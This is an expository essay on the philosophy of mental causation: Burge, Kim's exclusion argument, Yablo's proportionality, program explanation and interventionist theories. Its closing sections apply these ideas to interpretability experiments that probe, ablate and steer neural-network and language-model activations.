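Burge rejects the exclusion principle, because he accepts that mental and physical properties are distinct and that physical causation has no gaps. He suggests that people find the principle convincing because they picture a mental cause as giving a physical process an extra bump. He can also point to a difficulty in Kim's own account. Judisch argues that if Kim's case against nonreductive physicalism succeeds, it also defeats Kim's attempt to allow different physical states to realise the same mental property. The only way left to preserve mental causation would then be to identify each mental property with a single physical one.

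Burge gives no positive explanation of how two distinct events can each be enough for a movement, every time anyone acts, without this being a coincidence. He suggests that there may be nothing more to say about how mental events cause things than to state the regular patterns in which they do so, together with the neural patterns they require. There are precedents for this, such as Newton's account of how gravity behaves, which did not say how gravity works. But without gravity, Newton could not have explained why the planets stay in their orbits, whereas the movement of the woman's arm would still have a sufficient physical cause if her belief did nothing. The demand for a further explanation therefore seems fairer in the case of minds. According to Kobes, Burge agrees that how mental and physical causes work together is a real issue, on which metaphysical understanding would be welcome.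 If so, he and Kim disagree mainly about whether we should doubt mental causation until someone provides that understanding.

### Leiter and Miller on closet dualism

In *Closet Dualism and Mental Causation*, Leiter and Miller (1998) claimed that Burge had argued unsuccessfully for what was "in effect, dualism", while avoiding the word. This accurately described where he was heading. In 1993 he had said that the usual framework of nonreductive materialism could account for mental causation, but by 2010 he was calling himself a dualist. Still, none of the six steps in his argument from explanation assumes dualism, and a physicalist could accept all of them. The charge is more damaging to his reply to Kim, because Burge has since given up ways of explaining why the two causes don't compete that are available to a physicalist.

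Leiter and Miller also reject Burge's claim that science does not clearly support materialism. They answer that scientists have had great success without "disembodied spirits and immaterial properties", and that this is evidence against both. Burge can agree about spirits, but the argument against immaterial properties depends on whether contents are among them. If they are, psychologists have long used immaterial properties productively, and if they are not, the success of science is no argument against content. Still, scientists have repeatedly found that complicated things consist of simpler physical ones, so materialists have more than the "ideological dogma" that Burge complains of. Burge allows that this is a good reason to investigate whether thoughts are composed of physical things in the brain, but not yet a reason to believe that they are.

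Leiter and Miller's most serious objection is to Burge's method. Burge tells us to accept what successful explanations imply, but he doesn't tell us what to do if explanations from different fields imply different things. A neuroscientist explains a movement by a chain of events, each sufficient for the next, that doesn't include beliefs. A psychologist explains the same movement by a belief. Leiter and Miller say that accepting both explanations without asking how they fit together ignores the conflict that produced the problem.

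Burge would deny that there is a conflict, because he holds that neither explanation makes any specific assumption about the other. He seems right about this. In tracing the signals to a person's arm, a neuroscientist does not deny that the person believed something. The two explanations conflict only if we add that a complete chain of physical causes leaves no room for other causes, and that premise comes from philosophy, not neuroscience. But Burge's method would help little if neuroscientists did produce an explanation that conflicted with psychology, for instance by showing that people often act first and only later form the beliefs that are supposed to explain their actions.

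### Delić on explanations that do not interfere

Delić accepts that the explanations do not interfere with each other, but objects to what Burge infers from this. If physical causation is the transfer of energy or momentum, Burge has shown at most that it need not rule out causation of some other kind. It doesn't follow that both kinds exist, or that they can operate together. For example, a shopkeeper can say that the can came out of the vending machine because Gus paid 25 cents, and an engineer can say that it came out because a disc of a certain size tripped a lever. These explanations don't interfere with each other, but only the engineer's mentions a property that released the can.

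Delić thinks Burge therefore faces a dilemma. If Burge doesn't explain what mental causation is, he has no strong argument that it is compatible with physical causation. If he does explain it, he joins the metaphysical debate he called misguided.

The first half of the dilemma overlooks part of Burge's case. He thinks content is causally relevant because psychologists explain so much by it, and his point about interference is meant only to remove an objection. If we have good reason to believe that neural events move the woman's arm, and good reason to believe that her belief does, then we have good reason to believe that the two are compatible, even if we do not know how. People knew that both aspirin and rest relieved headaches before they could explain how either worked. As for the second half, Burge can consistently join the debate if he objected only to letting it decide whether thoughts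 have effects.

Delić also thinks Burge keeps psychology and neuroscience too far apart. Burge suggests that scientists may never find more than limited correlations between the brain and the more automatic parts of the mind. But William Bechtel, a philosopher of science, argues that researchers regularly assume a mental process is identical to a brain process, and improve their accounts of both by working out what follows. If this approach continues to succeed, Burge's own method will give us reason to accept these identities, because they will be part of successful explanations.

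The shopkeeper's explanation is harder for Burge to deal with. Like the explanation of the woman's reach, it is useful, supports correct predictions, and is compatible with a physical account. It doesn't help Burge to point out that the woman would have acted differently if she had believed something else, since a similar counterfactual is true of the quarter's value. The success of psychology gives us reason to think that content is not causally idle in the way the coin's value is, but to explain the difference Burge would need the account of causal relevance that Delić finds missing.

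## Tests of whether a higher-level property makes a difference

To show that a belief's content is unlike a coin's value, we need a general test of whether a property contributes to an effect or merely accompanies something that does, and philosophers have proposed several. Most of these philosophers had Kim's exclusion argument in mind, so they usually compare a mental property with the neural property that realises it. It is less clear how well the tests work for content, which depends on more than the brain.

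### A kettle and its light

The simplest test is counterfactual dependence. An effect depends counterfactually on a property of its cause if the effect would not have occurred had the cause lacked that property. Bob's cold depends on the virus in Alice's sneeze but not on the noise, since a silent sneeze would have infected him too.

This test can mislead when two events share a cause. Suppose an electric kettle's switch turns on both the heater and a red light. We would naturally say that if the light had not come on, the water would not have boiled, because the light stays off only when nobody has pressed the switch. But the light doesn't heat the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about minds. If one brain event is the only cause of both a feeling and the next brain event, it may be true that the second brain event would not have occurred without the feeling,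 even though the feeling causes nothing.

David Lewis, whose counterfactual theory of causation is the best known, did not allow this kind of reasoning, which goes from an effect back to its cause and then forward to another of the cause's effects. He held that we should keep the past as it was until just before the event, then imagine the smallest change that would remove the event. With the kettle, we imagine that the bulb burns out as someone presses the switch. The water still boils, so its boiling does not depend on the light.

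Whether a mental property passes this test depends on how it is related to the brain. Huxley could imagine the brain event occurring without the feeling it normally produces. He would expect the arm to move as usual, so the feeling would fail. A physicalist cannot remove the thirsty woman's belief and leave the neural property that guarantees it. The physicalist has to imagine her in a different neural state, one in which she doesn't believe there is water in the glass. In that state she would not reach for it, so the belief passes. But this change also removes the neural property, so the test doesn't show which of the two mattered.

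A cause can also fail the test because something else would have taken its place. For example, mains electricity can keep a hospital lamp on even though a backup battery would keep it on in a power cut.

Dualists can say that mental and physical causes overdetermine their effects in this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eugene Mills defends this view as the most plausible option for dualists.

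### A pigeon that pecks at red

Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that some causes are better suited to an effect than others. In his example, a pigeon named Sophie, trained to peck at anything red, sees a scarlet patch and pecks. The patch's being scarlet is sufficient for the pecking. If a sufficient cause left no room for others, the patch's being red would contribute nothing, which Yablo found absurd.

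In *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, Menzies divides Yablo's argument into two steps. The first is that a general property, such as being red, does not lose its influence to a more specific version of itself, such as being scarlet. The second is that mental properties are related to neural ones as being red is to being scarlet, or in a very similar way.

Yablo's *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* describes this relation as a kind of part-whole relation. Speeding home involves driving home and something more, so driving home is part of speeding home, though not in the spatial sense in which a hand is part of a body. He thinks mental states are parts of physical states in this non-spatial sense, and wholes do not compete with their parts as causes.

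This leaves open whether the mental state or the physical one is the better candidate for the cause. Yablo's answer is that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that nothing less would have been enough and nothing more was necessary. To make this exact, he says that x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. A cause c is then proportional to an effect if it meets two conditions:

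1. No part of c screens c off from the effect.
2. c screens off from the effect anything that c is part of.

Being red meets both conditions in Sophie's case. Being coloured, which is part of being red, does not screen off being red, because she would not have pecked at a green patch. She would have pecked at a crimson patch, so being red, which is part of being scarlet, screens off being scarlet. This is also why being scarlet fails the first condition.

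Similarly, suppose a man with a headache winces, and would still have winced had a different neural state realised his pain. The pain is then more proportional to the wince than the neural state is, which gives us a reason to cite the pain and not just the neural state.

Yablo states proportionality as a condition on being a cause, which seems too strong. It would imply that the scarlet of the patch did not cause the pecking and that the neural state did not cause the wince. He also describes a pigeon that pecks only at crimson. Being red is not enough to make this pigeon peck, so it fails the second condition, yet Yablo thinks nobody would conclude that the patch's redness made no difference. Proportionality seems more useful as a way to choose the best of several relevant properties than as a test of whether a property is relevant.

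The test also needs some restriction on what counts as a property. Suppose Sophie also pecks whenever someone taps on her cage, whatever colour she sees. Then *being red or coming with a tap* screens off being red, because a green patch and a tap would have been enough. This artificial property is also part of being red in Yablo's sense, so being red is no longer proportional to the pecking. Nobody would accept that result, but we can avoid it only if we already have some idea of which properties are genuine.

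*Crimson brain, red mind* attacks the second step of Yablo's original argument. Two specific versions of the same general property exclude each other, as nothing can be both scarlet and crimson all over. The paper argues that neural realisers do not meet this requirement. For example, nothing obvious prevents a brain from being in two states at once that would each be enough for pain. It adds that a looser version of Yablo's relation might escape the objections, but would no longer compete with existing theories of how minds relate to brains. These objections matter less for the test itself, because we can ask whether the man would have winced with a different neural state without deciding exactly how pain is related to its realisers.

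### Jackson and Pettit's program explanation

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed a more modest role for higher-level properties. Suppose water boiling in a closed flask cracks the glass. Particular molecules struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but if they had missed, others would have cracked it instead, because water at that temperature contains so many fast-moving molecules. The temperature ensures that some molecules will crack the glass, without itself striking it.

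Jackson and Pettit say that a higher-level property programs for an effect if its presence ensures that some lower-level property produces the effect. They had computers in mind, where a program can ensure that a machine will display the right answer while the circuits produce the display. When a flask cracks from heat, an explanation that cites the temperature is a program explanation, and one that follows the molecules is a process explanation. Someone who knew only the process explanation would not know that the flask would have cracked even if the molecules had moved differently.

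The woman's belief that there is water in the glass can program for her reaching in the same way. It ensures that she is in one of the many neural states that, given her thirst, would move her arm. Jackson and Pettit applied this to broad content too, since a property can ensure that someone has a suitable internal state even if the property itself is partly external.

They called programming properties causally relevant, but in a weaker sense than usual, because they held that only the lower-level property produces the effect. Kim concluded that their proposal leaves higher-level properties epiphenomenal. In his view, such properties give us information about the processes that produce the effect but do not help produce it.

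The vending machine example gives some support to Kim's reading. A coin's being a quarter more or less ensures that it has the size and shape that release the can, so being a quarter programs for the release. A program explanation can also be empty. The property of *having some property that will crack the flask* ensures that something will crack it, but learning that the water had this property does not explain why the flask cracked. So we cannot conclude that a property is a cause just because it programs for an effect.

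A programming property could still be a cause if causes don't have to produce their effects. In Jackson and Pettit's example, the water's temperature plausibly made the difference to whether the flask cracked, since cooler water would have left the glass intact but a different arrangement of equally hot molecules probably would not have. Anyone who thinks a cause must produce its effect will say that only the molecules caused the crack.

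### Woodward's interventions

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward developed a theory on which causes are what someone could, at least in principle, use to change their effects. The theory is called interventionism. It says that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, in at least some background circumstances. X and Y are variables, which means that each can take two or more values, as a light can be on or off. To count as an intervention on X with respect to Y, a change must meet three conditions:

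1. It sets the value of X, so that X's usual causes no longer do.
2. It affects Y only by way of X, if it affects Y at all.
3. It does not go along with changes in other causes of Y that act independently of X.

Smashing the kettle's light is an intervention on the light, and it makes no difference to the water. Drug trials show why the second condition matters. If doctors give patients a new headache pill and their headaches improve, the chemical may have helped, but so may the expectation of getting better. Doctors therefore give other patients a dummy pill, so both groups have the same expectation and only the chemical differs.

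Gebharter (2024) lists among the theory's advantages its closeness to scientific practice, its clear account of what causal claims mean, and its methods for discovering causes. The theory also seems to make it easy for mental properties to count as causes. For example, telling the thirsty woman that the glass contains petrol can change her belief, and she will then no longer reach for the glass.

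Baumgartner, in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, argues that mental properties in fact fail Woodward's test if they are distinct from the neural properties on which they supervene. With M again as the property of having the belief and P as its neural realiser, he reasons roughly as follows:

1. M supervenes on neural properties, so any change to M comes with a change to P or to whatever neural property has replaced it.
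2. P is a cause of the woman's movement, and it does not act by way of M.
3. So anything that changes M also changes another cause of the movement, which breaks the second or third condition on interventions.
4. So there is no possible intervention on M with respect to the movement.
5. So M does not cause the movement.

The person who mentions petrol has the same problem as a doctor who runs a trial without a placebo, because two things have changed and either might be responsible. The doctor can fix this by giving some patients a placebo, but there is no equivalent fix for the belief, because nobody can change M while holding P fixed.

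Baumgartner points out that this argument needs weaker premises than the usual exclusion arguments. It does not assume that an effect cannot regularly have two sufficient causes, so accepting overdetermination does not answer it. He also notes that several nonreductive physicalists had been relying on Woodward's theory to defend their view, which made the objection awkward for them.

### Mice without tails

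Larry Shapiro and Elliott Sober had already argued that this way of testing mental properties is a mistake. Their paper *Epiphenomenalism: The Dos and the Don'ts* (2006) takes as its model the experiments of August Weismann, a nineteenth-century biologist who tested whether parents pass on changes their bodies undergo during life. The resemblance between parents and offspring is poor evidence that the parents' bodies affect the offspring, because the inherited material in the parents' germ cells (the cells that become eggs and sperm) could be responsible for the traits of both.

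Weismann cut the tails off mice for several generations, and their young still grew normal tails. The experiment was fair because a mouse's tail and its germ cells are separate, so he could remove the tail without changing the germ cells. If the parents' tails had any effect on the tails of their young, it should have shown up.

According to Shapiro and Sober, anyone testing whether a property is epiphenomenal should follow Weismann and hold fixed any common causes of the property and its supposed effect. But they think it is a mistake to hold fixed the property's own realiser. For example, a physicist testing whether the temperature of a gas affects its pressure should make sure that nobody is squeezing the container at the same time. She can't raise the temperature while every molecule keeps its speed, but that is no evidence that temperature has no effect on pressure.

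Baltimore (2010), in *Defending the Piggyback Principle against Shapiro and Sober's Empirical Approach*, defends Kim against this criticism. According to the piggyback principle, a higher-level property with no causal powers beyond those of the property on which it supervenes does not cause the effect unless the two properties are identical. Someone who accepts this principle will not be persuaded by the impossibility of the experiment, since her case against mental causes never depended on one. But she then needs some other reason to think that a cause must have powers of its own, and the example of temperature counts against that claim.

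Woodward's reply to Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011), is similar to Shapiro and Sober's argument. He claims that exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to control for. A doctor controls for patients' expectations because someone could expect to get better without taking the chemical, and could take the chemical without expecting anything. M and P cannot vary independently in this way, because P guarantees M. Woodward therefore modifies his account so that an intervention on M may also change M's realiser. The change in P is part of changing M, rather than a separate causal route to the movement.

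The amendment is reasonable, but Baumgartner replies that it makes it unclear what it means to say that M causes the movement. Every intervention on M is now also a change to P, so any experiment would have the same results whether M and P both caused the movement or only P did.

Woodward can answer that there is nothing further to find out. If the woman's movements change when someone changes her belief, and no common cause explains this, then on his theory her belief causes her movements. An epiphenomenalist who insists that P alone might cause them must mean something else by causation, probably production. The amendment therefore doesn't settle which idea of causation is right, but it shows that interventionism gives no independent support to exclusion.

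Alexander Gebharter has restated the exclusion argument using causal Bayesian networks, diagrams of arrows and probabilities that researchers use to work out causes from data. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) considers his argument a serious challenge to Woodward's defenders, since interventionism depends on these networks. Roughly, once we know the value of P, learning the value of M tells us nothing more about what will happen, so an arrow from M to the movement seems superfluous. But the same reasoning can count against P. If the woman would reach for the glass in any neural state that realises her belief, then once we know she has the belief, learning her neural state tells us nothing more about whether she will reach.

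### When the realiser matters

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, worked out when a higher-level property or its realiser makes the difference to an effect. On their account, a property F makes a difference to an effect G if two conditionals are true:

1. If F were present, G would be present.
2. If F were absent, G would be absent.

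We decide whether a conditional is true by considering the possible situations most similar to the actual one, including some that differ from it slightly.

Three versions of the pigeon example show how the results can vary. In each, the patch is actually scarlet and the pigeon pecks.

- Sophie pecks at anything red, and the patch could easily have been crimson. Being red makes a difference. Being scarlet does not, because she would have pecked at the crimson patch as well.
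- Another pigeon pecks only at scarlet, and the patch could again easily have been crimson. Now being scarlet makes a difference. Being red does not, because the patch could easily have been red without her pecking.
- Sophie is back, but the trainer has only scarlet and green cards. If the patch had not been scarlet, it would have been green, and she would not have pecked. Being red and being scarlet both make a difference.

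Either the higher-level property or its realiser may exclude the other, or neither may. The outcome depends on whether the effect would still occur if the realiser changed in a way that could easily have happened. List and Menzies conclude that the exclusion principle, understood as a claim about difference-making, is not a general truth about causation, since whether it holds in a particular case depends on the facts.

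Whether a mental property makes a difference depends on the effect we want to explain. If the woman would still have reached for the glass if her neural activity had been slightly different, then her belief makes a difference to whether she reaches, and the exact pattern of activity does not. But if a physiologist wants to explain why her fingers followed one path and not another a few millimetres away, the exact pattern may make a difference while the belief does not. Psychologists and neuroscientists have to find out how often each happens.

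Awkwardly, the woman's neural state may then not be a cause of her reaching, even though it was sufficient for it. A physicalist who wants every movement to have a physical cause could point to a broader physical property that does make a difference, namely being in any one of the neural states that realise the belief. But if we leave aside the belief's dependence on surroundings, this property is present in exactly the cases in which the belief is. It is therefore tempting to say that the two are the same property, which is the kind of identity Kim recommended.

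Woodward (2014), in *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument*, treats the problem somewhat differently from List and Menzies. His basic test requires only that some intervention on X would change Y. The woman's neural state passes this test, because changing it to one in which she believes that the glass contains petrol would stop her reaching for it. On this view the belief and the neural state can both be causes, which seems closer to what most people believe about the brain than a theory on which the belief displaces the neural state.

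### Holding the brain fixed and changing the content

Woodward's reply relies on P guaranteeing M, which makes it impossible to change M while holding P fixed. A neural state does not guarantee broad content, so the content can be changed while the neural state is held fixed, at least in imagination. Comparing Nora with her twin does this, and it looks much more like Weismann's experiment than like trying to heat a gas without speeding up its molecules.

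We can hold a thing's internal make-up fixed and still find that one of its relational properties makes a difference. A rock's weight, for example, depends partly on the planet it is on. If we drop the same rock onto clay from the same height, it makes a shallower dent on the Moon than on Earth because it weighs less there. By contrast, whether someone is thinking about aluminium or twalum makes no such difference to how their arm moves.

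Yablo thinks this kind of argument sets too strict a standard for causes. Proportionality requires only that no *part* of a cause screen it off from its effect. He distinguishes thick beliefs, which include enough internal detail to explain the behaviour by themselves, from thin ones, which do not. A thick belief about water may fail the test, because one of its parts is an internal state that would have moved the woman's arm anyway. A thin belief has no such part, so ruling it out as a cause would require what Yablo calls superproportionality, the condition that a cause screen off every other candidate and that no other candidate screen it off.

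Yablo argues that hardly any cause could meet this condition. One reason, which comes from Bertrand Russell, is that a cause acts through intermediate events, and given the last of these, the effect would have occurred even without the original cause. Throwing a stone at a window would not be a cause of its breaking, since the stone's arrival screens off the throw. Yablo also gives a rough calculation, which assumes that each candidate is as likely as not to screen off any other. He finds a 56% chance that two candidates will both be eliminated, and a 94% chance that all of four will be. The first figure should be 50%, because he treats the two candidates' chances of surviving as independent when they can never both survive, but the correction makes little difference for larger numbers of candidates. The assumption that screening off is a matter of even chance is more doubtful.

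Yablo is right that causes need not meet superproportionality. But being screened off by something other than a part is sometimes good evidence that a property is idle. A fall in air pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, and the germ cells screen off a mouse's tail from the tails of its young. The air pressure is not part of the barometer, and the germ cells are not part of the tail. So besides pointing out that an internal state is not part of a thin belief, Yablo needs a reason to think that the belief's content is more like the throw of the stone than like the barometer.

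Yablo suggests several ways in which a relational state could suit an effect better than an internal one. W. V. Quine asked why a cat jumps onto a roof. The cat would have jumped in any of a great many brain states, which may share no feature an anatomist could describe, only that each would count as wanting to get onto that roof. Yablo also gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris, and there are indefinitely many ways he could think of himself as being there. As with the belief about water, this example is a reason to keep content in psychology but not broad content in particular, since an exact duplicate of Yablo in an exact duplicate of Paris would be just as anxious.

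He also describes someone who wins a game show because most of her beliefs about snack food are correct. Explaining her win by her true belief that salty snacks make people thirsty would be too specific, since she would also have won with different questions. Her win depends on her beliefs matching the facts, which a description of her brain alone could not capture.

His best example is catching a ball. Suppose one player sees the ball, while another is hallucinating but has an experience just like hers. A real ball happens to be where he seems to see one, but he cannot see it. Their brains are in the same state at that moment, and their hands start to move in the same way. If the wind then carries the ball to one side, the first player will see it move and adjust, while the second will probably miss. Her visual contact with the ball therefore makes a difference to whether she catches it,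 even with her brain state at that moment held fixed. But that relation continues to affect her while the ball is in the air, whereas Nora's relation to the pans she once cooked in does not continue to affect her.

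## Information a neural network carries and information it uses

Researchers can partly test by experiment whether an artificial neural network uses a piece of information that it carries. They can record every activation, run the same input again with one activation changed, and compare the outputs. These changes are interventions in roughly Woodward's sense. Nobody can change what a thirsty woman believes while leaving everything else in her brain as it was, but researchers can come much closer to making such an isolated change in a network.

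In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four things that can be true of an internal state. The state may carry information about something, meaning that it varies with that thing. The information may be useful for the system's goals. The information may be in a usable format, so that the rest of the system could extract it. And the system may actually use the information, in which case the state affects what happens next.

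A rat searching a maze for food may have a brain state that carries detailed information about the texture of the walls. This information doesn't help the rat find the food, but it would help if the rat wanted to climb out. The signals leaving an animal's eye carry useful information about which object the animal is looking at, but the brain has to process them extensively before a simple calculation could identify the object. A brain state could also carry useful information in a usable format without affecting anything the animal does.

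### What a probe shows

Researchers often use a linear probe to find out what information a layer of a network carries. The probe computes

prediction = w·h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations, or the value along the direction w. If that value is 2 and b is −1.5, the prediction is 0.5. If the probe is meant to tell cheerful texts from gloomy ones, a researcher might count any prediction above zero as "cheerful". She trains the probe by running many labelled texts through the network and adjusting w and b until the predictions match the labels as well as possible. The network itself stays the same. Then she tests the probe on new texts.

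If the probe does well on these, the activations carry information about mood that a weighted sum can extract. This is some evidence that the network can use the information, because its next layer also computes weighted sums. But the researcher chose w to predict mood, while the network's own weights come from training on another task and may not use this direction at all.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, describe an extreme case in which a network's middle layer has two parts. One part contains an accurate model of some aspect of the world, but the later layers take input only from the other. A probe would find the model of the world, although the network would produce the same outputs without it. They think something like this could easily happen in practice. When a layer has thousands of activations, some weighted sum of them will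 probably match some simple fact about the world, whether or not the network uses that sum.

A probe can even succeed because of the data rather than the network. For example, a table of how often words occur near each other already roughly indicates which cities belong to which countries, and a linear probe can recover this information from the table without the network. Researchers can test for this by replacing the network's early layers with a random function and seeing whether a probe does just as well. A probe's failure is inconclusive too, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't read.

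### Ablation, patching and steering

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers change the activations and let the later layers run as usual. They mainly do this in three ways:

- **Ablation** removes something, for example by setting a unit's activation to zero or by subtracting the part of the activations that lies along a direction.
- **Activation patching** replaces activations from one input with those that the network had on another input.
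- **Steering** adds a multiple of a direction to the activations: h' = h + αv, where v is the direction and α is the strength.

A very small network shows how these interventions differ from probing. It has one input, x, and two hidden units, h1 and h2, which both copy x. Its output is 2h1 + 0h2. A probe can read x perfectly from either unit, but the interventions have very different effects on the two. When x is 1, the outputs are:

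| Intervention | Output if applied to h1 | Output if applied to h2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| Ablation (set the unit to 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Patching (use the unit's value from a run with x = 3) | 6 | 2 |
| Steering (add 0.5) | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 |

So h2 carries the information but is idle.

If the output is instead max(h1, h2), the larger of the two activations, then both units and the output are at 1 when x is 1. Removing only h1 leaves the output at 1, because h2 is still at 1, and removing only h2 also leaves it at 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Anyone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither did anything. A null result from ablation therefore doesn't show that a unit is idle, since the network may have the same information somewhere else.

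Steering could still reveal that h1 matters here, because raising it to 3 raises the output to 3. But both units copy x, so no input produces a state in which h1 is 3 and h2 is 1. Interventions on large networks also often create states that no input would produce, which makes their results harder to interpret.

### Three early experiments

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Li and colleagues recount that the activation of a single unit predicted as accurately as the best methods of the time whether a review was favourable. Radford's team then held this "sentiment neuron" at a fixed value while the network wrote reviews. One value produced favourable reviews and the other unfavourable ones, so the unit's activation affected the writing, though each character also depended on much besides sentiment. A later paper questioned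 how large a part the unit plays in the network's predictions, but Li and colleagues find the paper's results unclear.

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, tests whether a network uses information it carries. They took a property that a probe could read from a language model's activations, such as whether a word was a noun or a verb, removed the directions that carried it, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. How easily a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model's predictions depended on it.

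Othello-GPT (2022) is a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They used probes to work out from its activations which pieces were on which squares. When they changed the activations to match a different board, the network tended to predict moves that were legal on that board. Later researchers found that the network also relies on unreliable shortcuts. So a network can use a piece of information and still do part of the same task in other ways.

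### Entropy and surprise in a language model

The entropy of a language model's probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) measures how uncertain the prediction is:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. If one token has a probability of 1, the entropy is 0. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, it is about 0.69 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The surprise of a token that actually appears is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

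Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, investigated why chat models are much less uncertain when they continue their own text than when they continue text from another source. They studied Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. They grouped the model's activations by the entropy of its next prediction and averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of entropy, so one can estimate the entropy from the activations alone. They found a similar curve for the surprise of the token the model had just received.

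To test whether the model used the entropy curve, they steered its activations towards each of 20 points along it, corresponding to entropies between 0 and 0.93 nats, and measured the entropy of the model's output. If the output fully followed the steering, each extra nat in the target would raise the output entropy by about one nat, giving a slope of 1. The measured slopes were 0.011 for chats and 0.035 for ordinary web text. Over the whole range, the output entropy moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in web text.

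Steering along the surprise curve had a much larger effect. Steering towards high surprise raised the output entropy, and steering towards low surprise lowered it, by roughly the size of the range steered through. The surprise curve is therefore a little like a car's accelerator, while the entropy curve is more like the speedometer, which shows the speed accurately but doesn't make the car go faster if someone pushes the needle.

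However, the two tests steered different layers by different amounts. For entropy, the researchers changed layers 4 to 20 and moved the activations by one and a half times the distance from the overall average to the target. For surprise, they changed layers 0 to 39 and moved the activations by half that distance. Weak steering is therefore unlikely to explain the entropy result, but the choice of layers could, because the test would have missed any effect if the model uses its entropy representation only after layer 20. The model might also carry the same information along other directions, as in the network with two copies of x. Asvin G. and Lindsey conclude that output entropy does not substantially depend on the representation they identified. This is reasonable for the layers they tested, but it leaves open whether the representation affects something else, such as what the model says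 when asked how confident it is.

They also have evidence about surprise that doesn't depend on steering. They gave the model the same context several times, each time adding a different next token, and measured the entropy of the following prediction. In one example the token was "were", which the model had ranked first, and in another it was "built", which was less expected but still plausible. The results roughly fitted the equation

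(H' − H)/H ≈ a(S − H)/H + β

where H is the entropy before the new token, H' is the entropy after it, S is the token's surprise, and a and β are constants that they estimated from the data. On average, the surprise of a token that the model itself chooses at random from its own probabilities equals the entropy H. So S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. Tokens with more surprise than expected tended to raise the entropy, and a was similar for chats and web text. But β was strongly negative for chats, which means that there the entropy fell even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Surprise is therefore only part of the reason that chat models are so certain of their own text.

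The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Adding a token puts the model in a state that text can produce, but "built" and "were" differ in meaning as well as in how surprising they are. Steering can leave the text unchanged, but it may produce activations that no text would.

### The same representation and a different effect

Asvin G. and Lindsey also tested whether the model could tell that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. For example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but they wrote the opening "Haggis is" for it. The model then finished the answer and said whether the opening was its own. For five topics on which it usually noticed, it gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 that someone else had written the opening.

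As a language model processes a text, it stores numbers for each token and can use them when processing later tokens. The researchers replaced the stored numbers for the user's request with those from a request for a description of haggis, which matched the opening. The probability of the verdict that someone else had written the opening then fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. In the reverse test, the model had chosen its own topic, and the researchers replaced the stored request with one for another topic. The model then wrongly reported that someone else had written the opening. This happened for all eight topics tested, but for three of them only when the researchers made the replacement after the answer had begun.

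The researchers tested whether the model detects the opening because the words are surprising. They divided the effect of the replacement into a part along the entropy and surprise directions and a remainder. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder had the full effect. So the surprise representation seems to be causally relevant to how uncertain the next prediction is, but not to this verdict. Similarly, the greeting's jauntiness was relevant to the colleague's surprise but not to her reply.

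### A spider that the model does not mention

In July 2026, Anthropic published a larger set of interventions on its Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The researchers first used a method to find directions in the model's activations that correspond to words. For each token, they calculated which small change to the activations would, on average over a thousand texts, make the model more likely to produce that token then or later. They could then see which words' directions were strongest while the model worked on a problem.

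In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The direction for "spider" was strong in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations and changed nothing else, the answer became "6". Across 50 prompts that needed an unstated step like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

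The exchange might have worked only because the "ant" direction already contained a little of the "6" direction. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by exchanging the answers directly, in different layers. Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the network than exchanging the answers, by about 17% on average. This supports their view that the model first identifies the animal and then uses that to find the number of legs.

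They also compared the part of a representation that a probe can read with the part that affects the answer. For 90 prompts with an unstated step, they built a probe for that step by averaging activations from other prompts that implied the same thing. They could express only 10–15% of the probe as a combination of word directions. Exchanging that part still changed the answer as expected in 61% of cases. Exchanging the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they kept the relevant word directions at their original values. The remainder therefore affected the answer mostly by changing the word directions in later layers. A probe that used all of this information would show very little about which part mattered to the answer.

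### Information that is used for one task and not another

In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and one of several tasks. The direction for "Spanish" was about equally strong in every task. The researchers replaced it with the direction for "French" while the model processed the question. When they asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French". When they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. They got the same pattern with most of the eight passages they tested.

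The information was present and usable in every task, but the model used this representation of it in some tasks and apparently not in others. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the difference between deliberate and automatic thinking in people. In a wider test, they removed the ten strongest word directions at each point in the text, except those for words the model was about to output. Heavy removal reduced accuracy to almost zero on questions with an unstated step, but hardly affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions or on judging whether a text was positive. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results from the text.

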